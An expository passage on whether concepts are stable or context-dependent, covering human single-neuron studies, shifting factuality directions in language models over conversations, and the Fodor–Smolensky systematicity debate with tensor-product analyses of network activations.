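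Casasanto and Lupyan take the most radical position, that people construct every concept for the occasion. Lebois and colleagues tested whether even a word's most obvious properties come to mind automatically. If "up" were part of the core of SKY, reading "sky" should make upward responses faster in any task. They found this effect only when the task drew attention to vertical position. Yee and Thompson-Schill (2016), in *Putting concepts into context*, object to how researchers have looked for cores. Memory researchers have usually treated only effects that appear in many contexts as informative about concepts. Researchers who follow this rule will find stable concepts because they exclude evidence that concepts vary with context.

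The experiment with "sky" is good evidence that the property of being up is not always active, but the concept SKY could still have a core made of other properties. Context also has to select from information a person already has, so someone who thinks about a bear's lungs only when reading about pneumonia must have had some lasting information about bears or animals beforehand.

Defenders of stable concepts accept that context changes what people retrieve, and most of their opponents accept that long-term memory holds lasting information. They disagree mainly about whether to use the word "concept" for the lasting information or for what people retrieve in a given context. Further experiments are unlikely to settle this if they only test whether a property comes to mind faster in one sentence than in another.

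It may be more useful to compare how well the two views explain other things that concepts do, such as combining. Default knowledge has the same problem as prototypes with combinations such as PET FISH. If people instead construct concepts as they need them, they could construct a suitable one for "pet fish", but this leaves unexplained how they do it.

### Typical birds and penguins in Antarctica

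The brain may also have both stable and flexible representations, in different places. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* (Folstein and Dieciuc, 2019) starts from the finding that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and people are quicker to call it a bird. But a penguin fits a scene in Antarctica better. Similarly, people judge milk more typical than tea for a doughnut shop, but the reverse for an afternoon break.

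Folstein and Dieciuc propose that the robin's advantage comes from a long-term store, in which it resembles many other birds, and that the penguin's comes from working memory, where people fit an item to a situation. Some of the evidence for the store comes from patients with semantic dementia, who have damage to the front of the temporal lobes. They first lose knowledge of the distinctive features of things, so they may classify butterflies as birds. Temporarily disrupting the same region in healthy people slows their naming of atypical items but not typical ones. Damage to a different network, in prefrontal and temporoparietal regions, makes it hard for people to select the knowledge that suits a task.

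A neural network model that Folstein and Dieciuc discuss similarly passes the stability test in one layer and fails it in the next. The pattern for a penguin is the same in every task in the earlier layer, but in the later layer it depends on what the model has to produce. There, the pattern is close to those for other birds when the task is to name the penguin's category, but closer to those for fish when the task is to list what a penguin can do.

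The evidence that the brain's store is equally stable is less direct. Most of the experiments did not vary the context, so they show that the store is organised by similarity but not that it stays the same when the context changes.

*Context free and context-dependent conceptual representation in the brain* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) varied the context. The researchers scanned people who read 192 pairs of words, one word at a time, and judged whether the words in each pair were related. Some pairs had an obvious link, such as "dog" and "leash", and others had almost none, such as "dog" and "keyboard". The analysis included 28 people.

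Gao and colleagues took two measures of word meaning from language models, one that ignores context and one that depends on it. An older model, word2vec, gives "apple" the same list of numbers whatever word it appears with. A later one, ELMo, gives it a different list after "kitchen" than after "keyboard". They removed the part of ELMo's similarities between words that its context-free layer could predict. They then looked for small regions of the brain where words with similar lists produced similar activity.

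Activity in the supramarginal gyrus, a region associated with verbal short-term memory, reflected the context-free meanings of individual words when people judged two words unrelated, but not when they found a link between them. Other regions, including parts of the left prefrontal cortex and the ventral temporal lobe, reflected the context-dependent meanings instead.

This could mean that people keep a word's fixed meaning in mind only until they find a context for it. But a region involved in short-term memory might be holding the word itself rather than the core of a concept. Brain scans also pool the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so they can't show whether any single neuron or fixed pattern of neurons keeps its content.

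### One person in two stories

In rodents and monkeys, many cells in the hippocampus respond differently when the animal's surroundings or task change. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in people. The recordings covered 737 single neurons or small clusters of neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, both in the medial temporal lobe, and came from 21 sessions with nine epilepsy patients.

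Before each experiment, the patient looked at more than 100 pictures, and the researchers chose two people or places, at least one of which had made a neuron respond. They wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu Waterfalls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan, who compliments the narrator's shirt. The other story about Jackie Chan has a different time, place and ending. Patients went through all four stories 10 to 15 times, retelling them from memory after each round.

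While the patients were learning the stories, 33 neurons responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of the 33 also responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person or place. The researchers could test 22 of these neurons during recall, and none responded differently to the two stories. However, six of the 22 no longer clearly distinguished the two people or places either. A neuron that doesn't respond to a person or place during recall can't be used to test whether its response depends on context, so the evidence from recall comes mainly from the other 16.

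Rey and colleagues failed to find a difference between the responses to the two stories. They also ran a statistical test of equivalence, which showed that the responses were effectively the same in at least 95 per cent of cases. A decoder trained on all the neurons in each session, including those that didn't respond to either person or place, identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time while the patients were learning the stories. It identified the story 46 per cent of the time, and chance was 50 per cent for both. Patients saw the same picture of Jackie Chan in both stories, which could have made the responses more alike, but the results were similar when the patients retold the stories without seeing the picture.

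The decoder's failure is also puzzling, because the patients knew which story they were in. Rey and colleagues suggest that the brain remembers meeting someone at a waterfall by activating one group of cells for the person and another for the waterfall, without changing either group. If so, some cells should have carried information about the story while Jackie Chan was on the screen. The researchers recorded an average of only about 35 neurons or clusters per session, so they could easily have missed those cells.

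### The same picture after different questions

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found cells that track context. They recorded 3,109 neurons in the hippocampus, the amygdala and two neighbouring regions of 16 epilepsy patients. In each of 300 trials, a patient read one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Brighter?", then saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that best answered the question. Each session used four pictures, so the same picture, of a biscuit for example, appeared after every question.

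This design can separate the effects of the picture, the question and the specific pairing of the two. The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for four kinds of neuron.

| Neuron responds to | Train, "Bigger?" | Biscuit, "Bigger?" | Train, "Brighter?" | Biscuit, "Brighter?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Question | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Picture and question separately | 10 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
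| Specific pairing | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Pylyshyn's subtraction works for the first and third neurons. Subtracting the biscuit's rate from the train's gives 8 after either question, even though the third neuron fires more after "Brighter?". For the fourth neuron, the result is 0 after one question and 8 after the other. This neuron is like the element for touching porcelain, because its activity depends on the combination of object and question.

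Bausch and colleagues found that 597 neurons tracked the picture, 200 tracked the question and only 50 responded to specific pairings of picture and question, with some neurons in more than one group. Chance alone would produce about three neurons in each group. Across all the neurons, including those with no significant response, the effect of the picture was much larger than in shuffled data (0.114 compared with 0.034), while the effect of the pairing was only slightly larger (0.036 compared with 0.034).

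A decoder gave similar results. It was trained to recognise pictures after some questions and tested after others, and it was right 99.5 per cent of the time, as often as when the questions were the same. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The neurons' information about the picture therefore hardly depended on the question. A decoder for the question was right 87 per cent of the time, but 76 per cent when tested on new pictures, so information about the question depended somewhat on the picture. Guessing the question would be right 20 per cent of the time.

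However, 73 of the 597 picture neurons (about one in eight) also tracked the question, and in the hippocampus about one in five did. One neuron responded only to a hamburger, but more strongly when the question was which thing the patient had last seen in real life. Of the 73, only 18 also showed a significant pairing effect. The other 55 are more like the third neuron in the table, so their firing rate changes with context but can still distinguish the pictures. If a later stage received only one such neuron's firing rate, a change of question could have the same effect on it as a change of picture. Additional input from neurons that track the question could prevent this.

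The counts don't show how common each kind of neuron is in the brain. Before the experiment, the researchers showed each patient about 100 pictures and chose the four they expected to yield the most neurons that respond to only one of the four. They didn't choose the questions this way, so comparing 597 with 200 exaggerates the share of picture neurons.

The way the pictures were selected may also have led the researchers to miss pairing neurons. A neuron that responds to a train only when someone is judging brightness would probably stay silent when the patient just looked at a train, so it wouldn't lead the researchers to choose that picture. Bausch and colleagues reply that selecting the pictures did not bias the result towards stability, because the responses from the first viewing carried over to the main task. This is good evidence that the picture neurons are stable, but it doesn't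 show how many pairing neurons the procedure missed. Each session included only 20 pairings, so many neurons that respond to one specific pairing would never have been tested with it.

The study by Rey and colleagues has the same limitation, since they also chose people and places that made neurons respond outside the stories. But the two studies tested different kinds of context. A story about a waterfall gives Jackie Chan a background without changing what the patient has to notice about him. The question "Bigger?" changes what the patient has to do with a picture, which Bausch and colleagues call *interactive* context. They compare it to judging a melon's price in a supermarket and its taste at home.

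The results may not conflict even without this difference. If one in eight of the neurons in the story experiment had tracked the story, the chance of finding no more than one among 33 would be about 8 per cent. Bausch and colleagues could also detect smaller effects, because they showed each picture about 30 times after each question, compared with 10 to 15 times per story in the other study.

If picture and question neurons are mostly separate, the brain needs some way to connect them. Bausch and colleagues found that when a picture neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired, a question neuron in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment but remained afterwards, as expected if the task had strengthened the connections. The evidence comes from only 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and the effect was significant in individual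 sessions for only two of the patients.

### Concept cells overnight

In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) followed 1,415 neurons or small clusters in 17 epilepsy patients through a night's sleep. They counted 86 as concept cells because each responded to only one of the pictures the patients saw and also to the written name of what it showed. In the evening, the patients learned a story made from up to 12 of the pictures, and they recalled it that evening and again the next morning.

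The concept cells already responded to their preferred pictures and names before the patients saw the story, and many kept the same preference for at least 24 hours. During recall, the concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more before the patients saw the picture. Learning a new story therefore did not seem to give the cells new content.

During deep sleep, pairs of concept cells in the hippocampus tended to fire together, especially during brief bursts of fast activity called ripples. In these bursts, their firing had an average correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.04 for pairs of neurons that responded to none of the story's pictures. But the cells did not replay the story in order. Of 28 pairs of picture-selective hippocampal neurons with a clear firing order, 11 fired in the order of the story, which is no better than chance. In rodents, by contrast, place cells often fire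 during sleep in the order the animal visited the places.

Sleeping patients can't report what is in mind, so we can't confirm that a cell for a person still stands for that person during sleep. The evidence that the joint firing reflects the story is also limited. Pairs that fired together more during recall also tended to do so in deep sleep, with a correlation of 0.20. The correlation with their joint firing before the experiment was 0.22. Niediek and colleagues treat only the first correlation as significant, but the second was tested on about half as many pairs. Some of the cells may already have been firing together before the experiment.

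### Directions that flip during a conversation

A long conversation can change the context far more than a question or a short story does, so language models allow a harder test of stability. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that seemed to represent whether an answer is factual. They asked Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded its activations as it processed the answer "yes" or "no". They then found the direction that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

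For each question, they then subtracted the wrong answer's score along this direction from the right answer's score. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, this *margin* is 3. If the scores swap, the margin is −3, and the wrong answer now scores as factual.

In the simplest test, a user told the model it was "opposite day" and asked it to give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the margins became negative, even for basic science questions that were not part of the conversation. A direction for right and wrong answers to ethical questions also flipped. The original direction may have tracked the answer the model was *supposed* to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples when searching for a new direction, so that it had to pick out the true answers in both situations.

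The new direction still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to claim that chakras had spiritual power and eventually described itself as a god. The margins for basic science questions stayed positive, but those for questions about chakras became negative. The model's accuracy fell from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions and from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had much the same effect on questions about its consciousness. Gemma had not written its side of either conversation, but the result was similar when the researchers repeated the one about consciousness with Gemma's own replies.

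The direction's content may have stayed the same despite these results. Someone who comes to believe in chakras will call new sentences true, but will mean the same thing by "true" as before. If the direction's content had simply reversed, the science questions should have flipped too. The direction may have stood all along for something like "what the character I am playing would accept", in which case its content was stable and the researchers mislabeled it.

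Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as the explanation. When they gave the model a script in which two AI models argued about whether they were conscious, the margins swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margins, presumably because it didn't give the model a role. As with the neurons, what the system was doing seems to have mattered more than what was in the background, although the comparison is loose.

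On either reading, the direction is an unreliable detector of false statements, because it classifies some of them as factual once the conversation has gone far enough. Sparse autoencoders could similarly mislead researchers, who usually assume that an item's label applies throughout a text.

The pattern for a single word can also change within one text. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which C. F. Park and colleagues gave language models long sequences of words produced by a random walk on a grid. The words' usual meanings had nothing to do with their places on the grid, but as the sequence went on, the models' representations of them came to reflect those places. This resembles Smolensky's coffee example more than the factuality direction does, because the context changes the representation of the word itself.

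Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and concepts. The effect was somewhat weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, and one with 4 billion showed little change. They also measured the factuality direction after the model had received an answer, so they couldn't test whether it influenced which answer the model gave. In separate experiments, they changed the activations before the model answered, and the same change sometimes had opposite effects on its answers at different points in a conversation. This is more direct evidence that how a model uses a direction can depend on context, although the activations they changed were at a different point in the text from the ones that flipped.

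## Can separable units explain structured thought?

"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" combine the same three concepts but express different thoughts. A theory that explains thought by its units must therefore account for how the mind records their arrangement. It must also account for why people who can think one of these thoughts can apparently always think the other.

### The argument from systematicity

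In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this ability counts against *connectionism*, the approach that models the mind as a network of simple connected elements. They defended the *classical* view that the mind works on structured symbols, much as a computer program does. On this view, people think in a *language of thought*, an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar. Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, breaks the argument down into three claims and a dilemma:

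1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The only plausible explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same reusable parts, and that what a thought means depends on its parts and their arrangement.
3. A system of representations with such parts is, by definition, classical.
4. A network without such parts therefore can't explain systematic thought, and a network with them is just one way of running a classical system.

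Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first claim by comparing native speakers with someone who has memorised a phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, their thoughts don't have such gaps either. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that the same is true of most animals' thoughts. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Their claim resembles Evans's Generality Constraint, but they meant it to describe actual thinkers, so evidence could refute it.

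The second claim is an inference to the best explanation. If each thought were a single symbol without parts, being able to think one thought would not imply being able to think a related one, just as understanding "rabbit" does not imply understanding "tree". The parts must also keep the same meaning across thoughts. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this example against Smolensky's suggestion that the patterns representing a concept in different contexts share only a family resemblance. To answer this objection, Smolensky would need to show how a network's later stages extract the same content from such patterns.

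Fodor and Pylyshyn also defined "part" strictly. The word "Mary" is literally part of the sentence "John loves Mary". A sub-concept that represents having a handle is not part of the concept CUP in this sense, even if it helps to define it. Dividing concepts into sub-concepts therefore doesn't explain how whole concepts combine into thoughts.

### The binding problem

Many methods for interpreting networks, including sparse autoencoders, treat an activation list as a sum of directions. A plain sum doesn't preserve how the parts were arranged. Suppose the list for cats is (1, 2) and the list for dogs is (3, 1). The sentences "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" share a verb, so we can leave it out. The first sentence gives (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3), and the second gives (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3). Because the sums are identical, no later stage could recover from this list which animals are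 doing the chasing.

The same problem arises in vision. If a network represented a scene by adding its representations of red, blue, square and circle, a red square beside a blue circle would have the same representation as a blue square beside a red circle. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*, the question of how a system records which items go with which positions or properties.

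One possible solution is a separate unit for each word in each position, such as CATS-AS-SUBJECT and DOGS-AS-OBJECT. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that CATS-AS-SUBJECT and CATS-AS-OBJECT would then share only the labels researchers give them. A mind could have one without the other, so its thoughts would be systematic only by accident.

They also pointed out that this approach would require a very large number of units. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate exactly the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because MARY-AS-OBJECT doesn't specify whether someone loves or hates her. Avoiding this requires units as specific as JOHN-WHO-LOVES-MARY. With only 1,000 names and 100 verbs, there would be 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 of these, or 100 million.

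### Binding by multiplication

In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky proposed a solution that uses multiplication as well as addition. It divides a structure into *fillers*, such as the words in a sentence, and *roles*, such as subject and object. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the method multiplies every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list. The products form a grid of numbers, or matrix, called a *tensor product*.

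Suppose the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Binding cats (1, 2) to the subject role gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Binding dogs (3, 1) to the object role gives a matrix with the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). The sum of the two matrices represents the whole sentence.

| Sentence | Plain sum of the words | Tensor product, first row | Tensor product, second row |
|---|---|---|---|
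| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

The matrices differ, so they preserve the arrangement. To find the subject of the first sentence, a later stage takes the dot product of each row with the subject role. The results are (1, 3) · (1, 0) = 1 and (2, 1) · (1, 0) = 2, which give (1, 2), the list for cats. Using the object role (0, 1) instead gives (3, 1), the list for dogs.

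With these simple roles, each word has its own column in the matrix. Smolensky's method also works when the roles are spread across the network. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (−1, 1), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the rows (−2, 4) and (1, 3), and all four numbers depend on both words. The dot products of these rows with the subject role are 2 and 4. Dividing them by 2, the role's dot product with itself, gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats". The same steps with the object role give 6 and 2, then (3, 1), the vector for "dogs".

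The roles don't have to be at right angles either. A network can recover every filler exactly as long as no role's list is a weighted sum of the others, although it may need to read each role with a list other than the role's own. Lists of two numbers allow only two such roles. If a third role is in use, the fillers interfere with one another, much like features in superposition.

A network that builds its representations this way can represent "dogs chase cats" as soon as it can represent "cats chase dogs", since both use the same fillers and roles. It also doesn't need a separate unit for every pairing of filler and role, because any name can fill even a role as specific as "subject of the second clause".

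### Are the parts really there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that this solution doesn't work. One of their objections is that tensor products don't really contain their parts. Nobody can write "cats chase dogs" without writing "cats", but a network can hold the rows (−2, 4) and (1, 3) although neither (1, 2) nor (3, 1) occurs in it. On the classical view, mental processes respond to the parts of a thought. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the parts of a tensor product can't play this causal role because the product doesn't contain them.

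They also objected that a matrix can be split in more than one way. The rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) mean that cats chase dogs if the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the roles are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the same rows bind (2, 1.5) to the subject role and (1, −0.5) to the object role. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that the network's wiring determines which split is right. A classical system also needs something to make it divide "Jack loves Jill" into words instead of "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill".

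A third objection, from Fodor and McLaughlin, is that Smolensky's theory allows thought to be systematic when it should require it. They accepted that he could wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent "Mary loves John". But he could equally wire one in which the ability to represent "John loves Mary" goes with the ability to represent some unrelated thought. Guarini answers that this is a fair complaint about networks in general but not about networks that use tensor products, which are systematic by design.

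The classical view may not provide the guarantee either. According to Martínez-Manrique, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa thinks that neither side can explain systematicity without extra assumptions. For example, a language of thought could have a grammar that allows JOHN only as a subject. It would have reusable parts, but its users couldn't think that Mary loves John.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes how a network can extract the parts of a symbolic structure exactly, provided it isn't holding too many. Later stages can therefore respond to the subject of a sentence even if the list of numbers representing the subject appears nowhere in the network. Smolensky also denies that such a network merely runs a classical system. Symbols usefully describe the information it holds, but it processes this information by satisfying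 many loose constraints at once, whereas a classical system applies rules one after another.

Smolensky later answered the criticism at greater length. According to Fodor's summary in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Smolensky argued that the network's activations encode classical trees, which are diagrams of how the parts of a sentence fit together, and that the structure of these trees explains how concepts combine. Fodor still wasn't satisfied, because he thought a tree that is only encoded can't cause anything.

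Part of this dispute is about what it means for a part to be "there" in a representation. A compressed text file doesn't contain the original words as readable letters, but a program can recover and use them. The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished systems whose complex representations literally contain their parts from systems that only have a reliable way to build complex representations and take them apart. He thought the second kind was enough to explain systematicity. Whether the parts of a tensor product have causal effects is a factual question, and researchers can test it by changing one part and observing what the network does.

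### Replacing a network's representations with a formula

Smolensky designed tensor products by hand, and for decades nobody knew whether ordinary networks learn anything like them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, presents the most thorough evidence so far that they do.

The researchers first guess which fillers and roles a network uses. They then build a formula that adds up tensor products, as in the example above, and adjusts the result to fit the network's own coordinates. They train the filler and role lists to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's activations. Finally, they replace the activations with that output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

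They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends of the list, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They trained each of four network designs ten times on each task. The best roles specified a letter's position from both ends, such as "second from the left and fourth from the right". With these roles, the networks gave completely correct answers on more than 99 per cent of new lists on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, and on 97 per cent in the other.

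Two comparisons suggest that the formula didn't succeed just because it had many adjustable numbers. Roles based on a letter's neighbours did worse than roles based on its position, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles. A formula that gave every letter the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, did badly on all three tasks. It did well only when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. The networks seem to have learned to record structure when the task required it.

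### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS. They guessed that a model's activations at a full stop summarise the sentence before it. To check this, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from those activations alone. It was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It typically reproduced, word for word, more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of a set of longer sentences with varied grammar.

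The researchers replaced the full-stop activations with the output of a formula and gave it to the same reconstruction network. For the simple sentences, a formula using subject, verb and object roles worked perfectly for all seven models. For the lists, roles based on position did about as well as the real activations. For the longer sentences, position again worked well, and much better than grammatical roles. The full-stop activations therefore seem to record word order more than who did what to whom. Someone can memorise the word order of a sentence without understanding it, so this is weaker evidence about thought than about memory.

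For the longer sentences, the formula's output worked better than the activations it imitated. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reconstruction network was right 71 per cent of the time with the real activations and 96 per cent with the formula's output. McCoy and colleagues think the model implements a symbolic structure imperfectly, and that the formula is a cleaned-up version of that structure. This is plausible, since the reconstruction network was trained only on real activations and must have learned the structure from them. But the formula also has the advantage of starting from the exact words and their positions, some of which the model may have lost by the time it reaches the full stop.

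These results show what a separate network can read from a language model's activations, but the model itself may not use that information. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. In each task, they replaced the activations at every layer for all the parts of the input that varied between problems, then let the model finish the task. With roles designed for the task, such as "adjective that describes the object", the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six.

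The best formula assumed that each word's activations also encode all the earlier words in the input. Formulas that assumed the activations encode only the word itself did worse. Looking only at a word's activations would therefore not be enough to find its role in a sentence.

### Moving a word to a new role

If the representation of a sentence is a sum of fillers bound to roles, we can edit it by subtracting one binding and adding another. In the first numerical example, subtracting the matrix for cats as subject and adding one for birds as subject would turn "cats chase dogs" into "birds chase dogs". McCoy and colleagues made edits like this to GPT-OSS's activations, using the bindings from their fitted formula.

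Some edits replaced a filler. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, for example, should have changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked about 98 per cent of the time. Others kept the filler and changed its role. In one example, the model had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, and the edit should have made it respond as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The table gives the success rates for several edits that changed roles.

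| What the edit moved | Successful edits (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Two numbers, which swapped places in a sum | 98 |
| A letter, from one list to another in a computer program | 95 |
| An adjective, from the object to the subject | 98 |
| A phrase such as "near the runner", from the object to the subject | 89 |
| A clause such as "who the painter advised", from the object to the subject | 96 |

Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90 per cent. Edits that followed the structure of the sentence worked well, while those that followed only the order of the words usually failed, so the model was not just tracking word order. The researchers could usually replace a filler by editing only the activations for that word, but changing a role worked much less well unless they also edited the activations for other words.

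This is good evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that such parts have no effects of their own. The list for "polite" need not occur anywhere in the activations, yet changing its role changes what the model does in specific, predictable ways. Fodor could reply that the whole pattern of activity is still the cause. But we usually accept that something is a cause if changing it alone has the expected effect, as in Salzman's experiments on monkeys' perception of motion.

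The edits also do well on the test of independent changeability. Editing a filler together with its role seems more precise than Mueller and colleagues' method of turning up single features, although the comparison is loose because the tasks and measures differed.

### Pairings the formula had never seen

A formula could do all this with units like CATS-AS-SUBJECT if training gave it a separate pattern for every pairing of a word and a role. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings when fitting the formula, then tested it on lists that contained them. For example, the fitting data might include the letter C in many positions and other letters in third position, but never C in third position. If the network had stored each pairing as a separate unit, the formula could not have predicted the patterns for the missing pairings.

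They compared the results with a demanding standard, a guesser who knows which letters are left over but not where they go. If a list contains three hidden pairings, the three leftover letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the guesser will be right one time in six. The formula did much better than this for nearly all the small networks, all seven language models at the full stop, and five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. The exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and one of the network designs on the interleaving task.

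The networks had been trained on these pairings, which were new only to the formula. The experiment therefore shows that networks use the same filler consistently across roles, but not that they can handle pairings they have never seen. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a review, makes a similar distinction and describes how researchers have gradually moved from studying systematic representations to testing systematic behaviour.

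Neural networks can fail to handle a familiar word in a new role. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject during training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object. Perhaps such networks develop consistent representations only for the combinations in their training data. The spot-drawing networks of Liang and colleagues failed in a similar way. People don't seem to need to encounter Mary as an object of love before they can think that John loves her, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain this ability.

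### What kind of explanation this is

The researchers supplied the roles themselves. A formula that works shows that the network's activations fit those roles, but the network may use simpler ones. For example, a network that records only a letter's position from the left would also fit a formula that specifies its position from both ends. Several other methods of binding are special cases of the same general formula, so its success doesn't show which method a network uses. It also doesn't explain how a network computes these patterns, since most networks have no component that calculates tensor products.

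The tests were also narrow. The sentences came from templates, and only GPT-OSS went through the full set of replacements and edits, which took more than 3,000 GPU hours. Nobody has shown that the same kind of formula can describe a model's activations while it writes an essay or holds a conversation.

McCoy and colleagues argue that their results support *limitivism*, a position between the two sides of the old debate. It holds that networks approach symbol systems but realise them only approximately. One reason the researchers give is that the edits to GPT-OSS succeeded only 90 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because edits to a perfectly symbolic network could also fail if their formula were slightly wrong. The better results from the cleaned-up full stops are more convincing, but they don't show whether the deviations from the formula are useful or just noise.

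Either way, the result weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. If these networks implement a classical system, they learned to do so from examples, without anyone designing them to. The classical description is then correct at one level, but it doesn't explain where the structure came from. The language models learned from text written by people, whose thoughts are presumably already systematic, so studying them can't show how human thought became systematic.

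### Evidence for a language of thought in people

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum make the modern case for the classical view in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They describe a language of thought by six properties that tend to occur together. Its parts are discrete and keep their identity in different roles. It can also apply predicates to things, contain logical words such as "not" and "or", support inferences automatically, and represent abstract kinds as well as appearances.

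Some of their evidence comes from experiments on how people keep track of objects they see. In one kind, a picture appears briefly on a moving shape, and people then identify an item that appears on the same shape or a different one. They are faster when the item matches the picture and appears on the same shape, even if the picture showed a fish and the item is the word "fish". The visual record of an object therefore seems to include what kind of thing it is as well as how it looks. People can also forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation, which we would expect if the two were separate parts of the record.

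They also discuss a study of infants by Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues. Infants aged 12 and 19 months saw two objects with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, with only its top showing. When the other object came out from behind the screen, the infants could have worked out which one was in the cup. They looked longer if the cup turned out to contain the wrong object. This resembles the inference "A or B, not A, therefore B", at an age when children know few words. But the infants might have kept a list of two possibilities and crossed one off, without a representation of "or".

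Evidence of this kind supports separable parts more strongly than it favors symbols over tensor products, because tensor products also have discrete parts, fillers that can change roles and, with suitable roles, predicates. The most important difference may be whether the parts keep their identity when bound. Martin and Doumas (2019) argue in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* that a brain that bound items by multiplication could not combine concepts as people do.

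With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), cats as subject has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), while cats as object has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). Multiplying these matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives 0, so the two patterns have no more in common than patterns for unrelated things. The written word "cats", by contrast, has the same four letters in both positions. Like Smolensky's coffee patterns, a tensor product therefore passes the test of stability only in the sense that a later stage can recover the same filler from both patterns. The experiments with hidden pairings suggest that trained networks do keep the filler consistent in this sense. We don't know whether the brain binds by multiplication. McCoy and colleagues suggest using their method on brain recordings, but they haven't yet done so.

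### Is thought only partly systematic?

Critics have also questioned the first premise, that thought is systematic. According to Martínez-Manrique, several philosophers denied that animals without language show the kind of systematicity in the example of John and Mary. The direction and distance in a bee's dance, for instance, can't be swapped the way John and Mary can. Toni Gomila and colleagues argued in 2012 that only the abilities people acquire through language are systematic, and that their systematicity comes from the structure of sentences.

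Martínez-Manrique thinks that these criticisms leave the classical argument intact for the part of thought that is systematic. If language makes human thought systematic, we still have to explain how, and the obvious explanation is that sentences have reusable parts. He proposes that people have two kinds of concept, which belong to two systems of thinking. One kind recombines freely, as Fodor and Pylyshyn described. The other is more limited, and a different mechanism might explain it better. This resembles Shea's contrast between deliberate thought and the brain's special-purpose systems.

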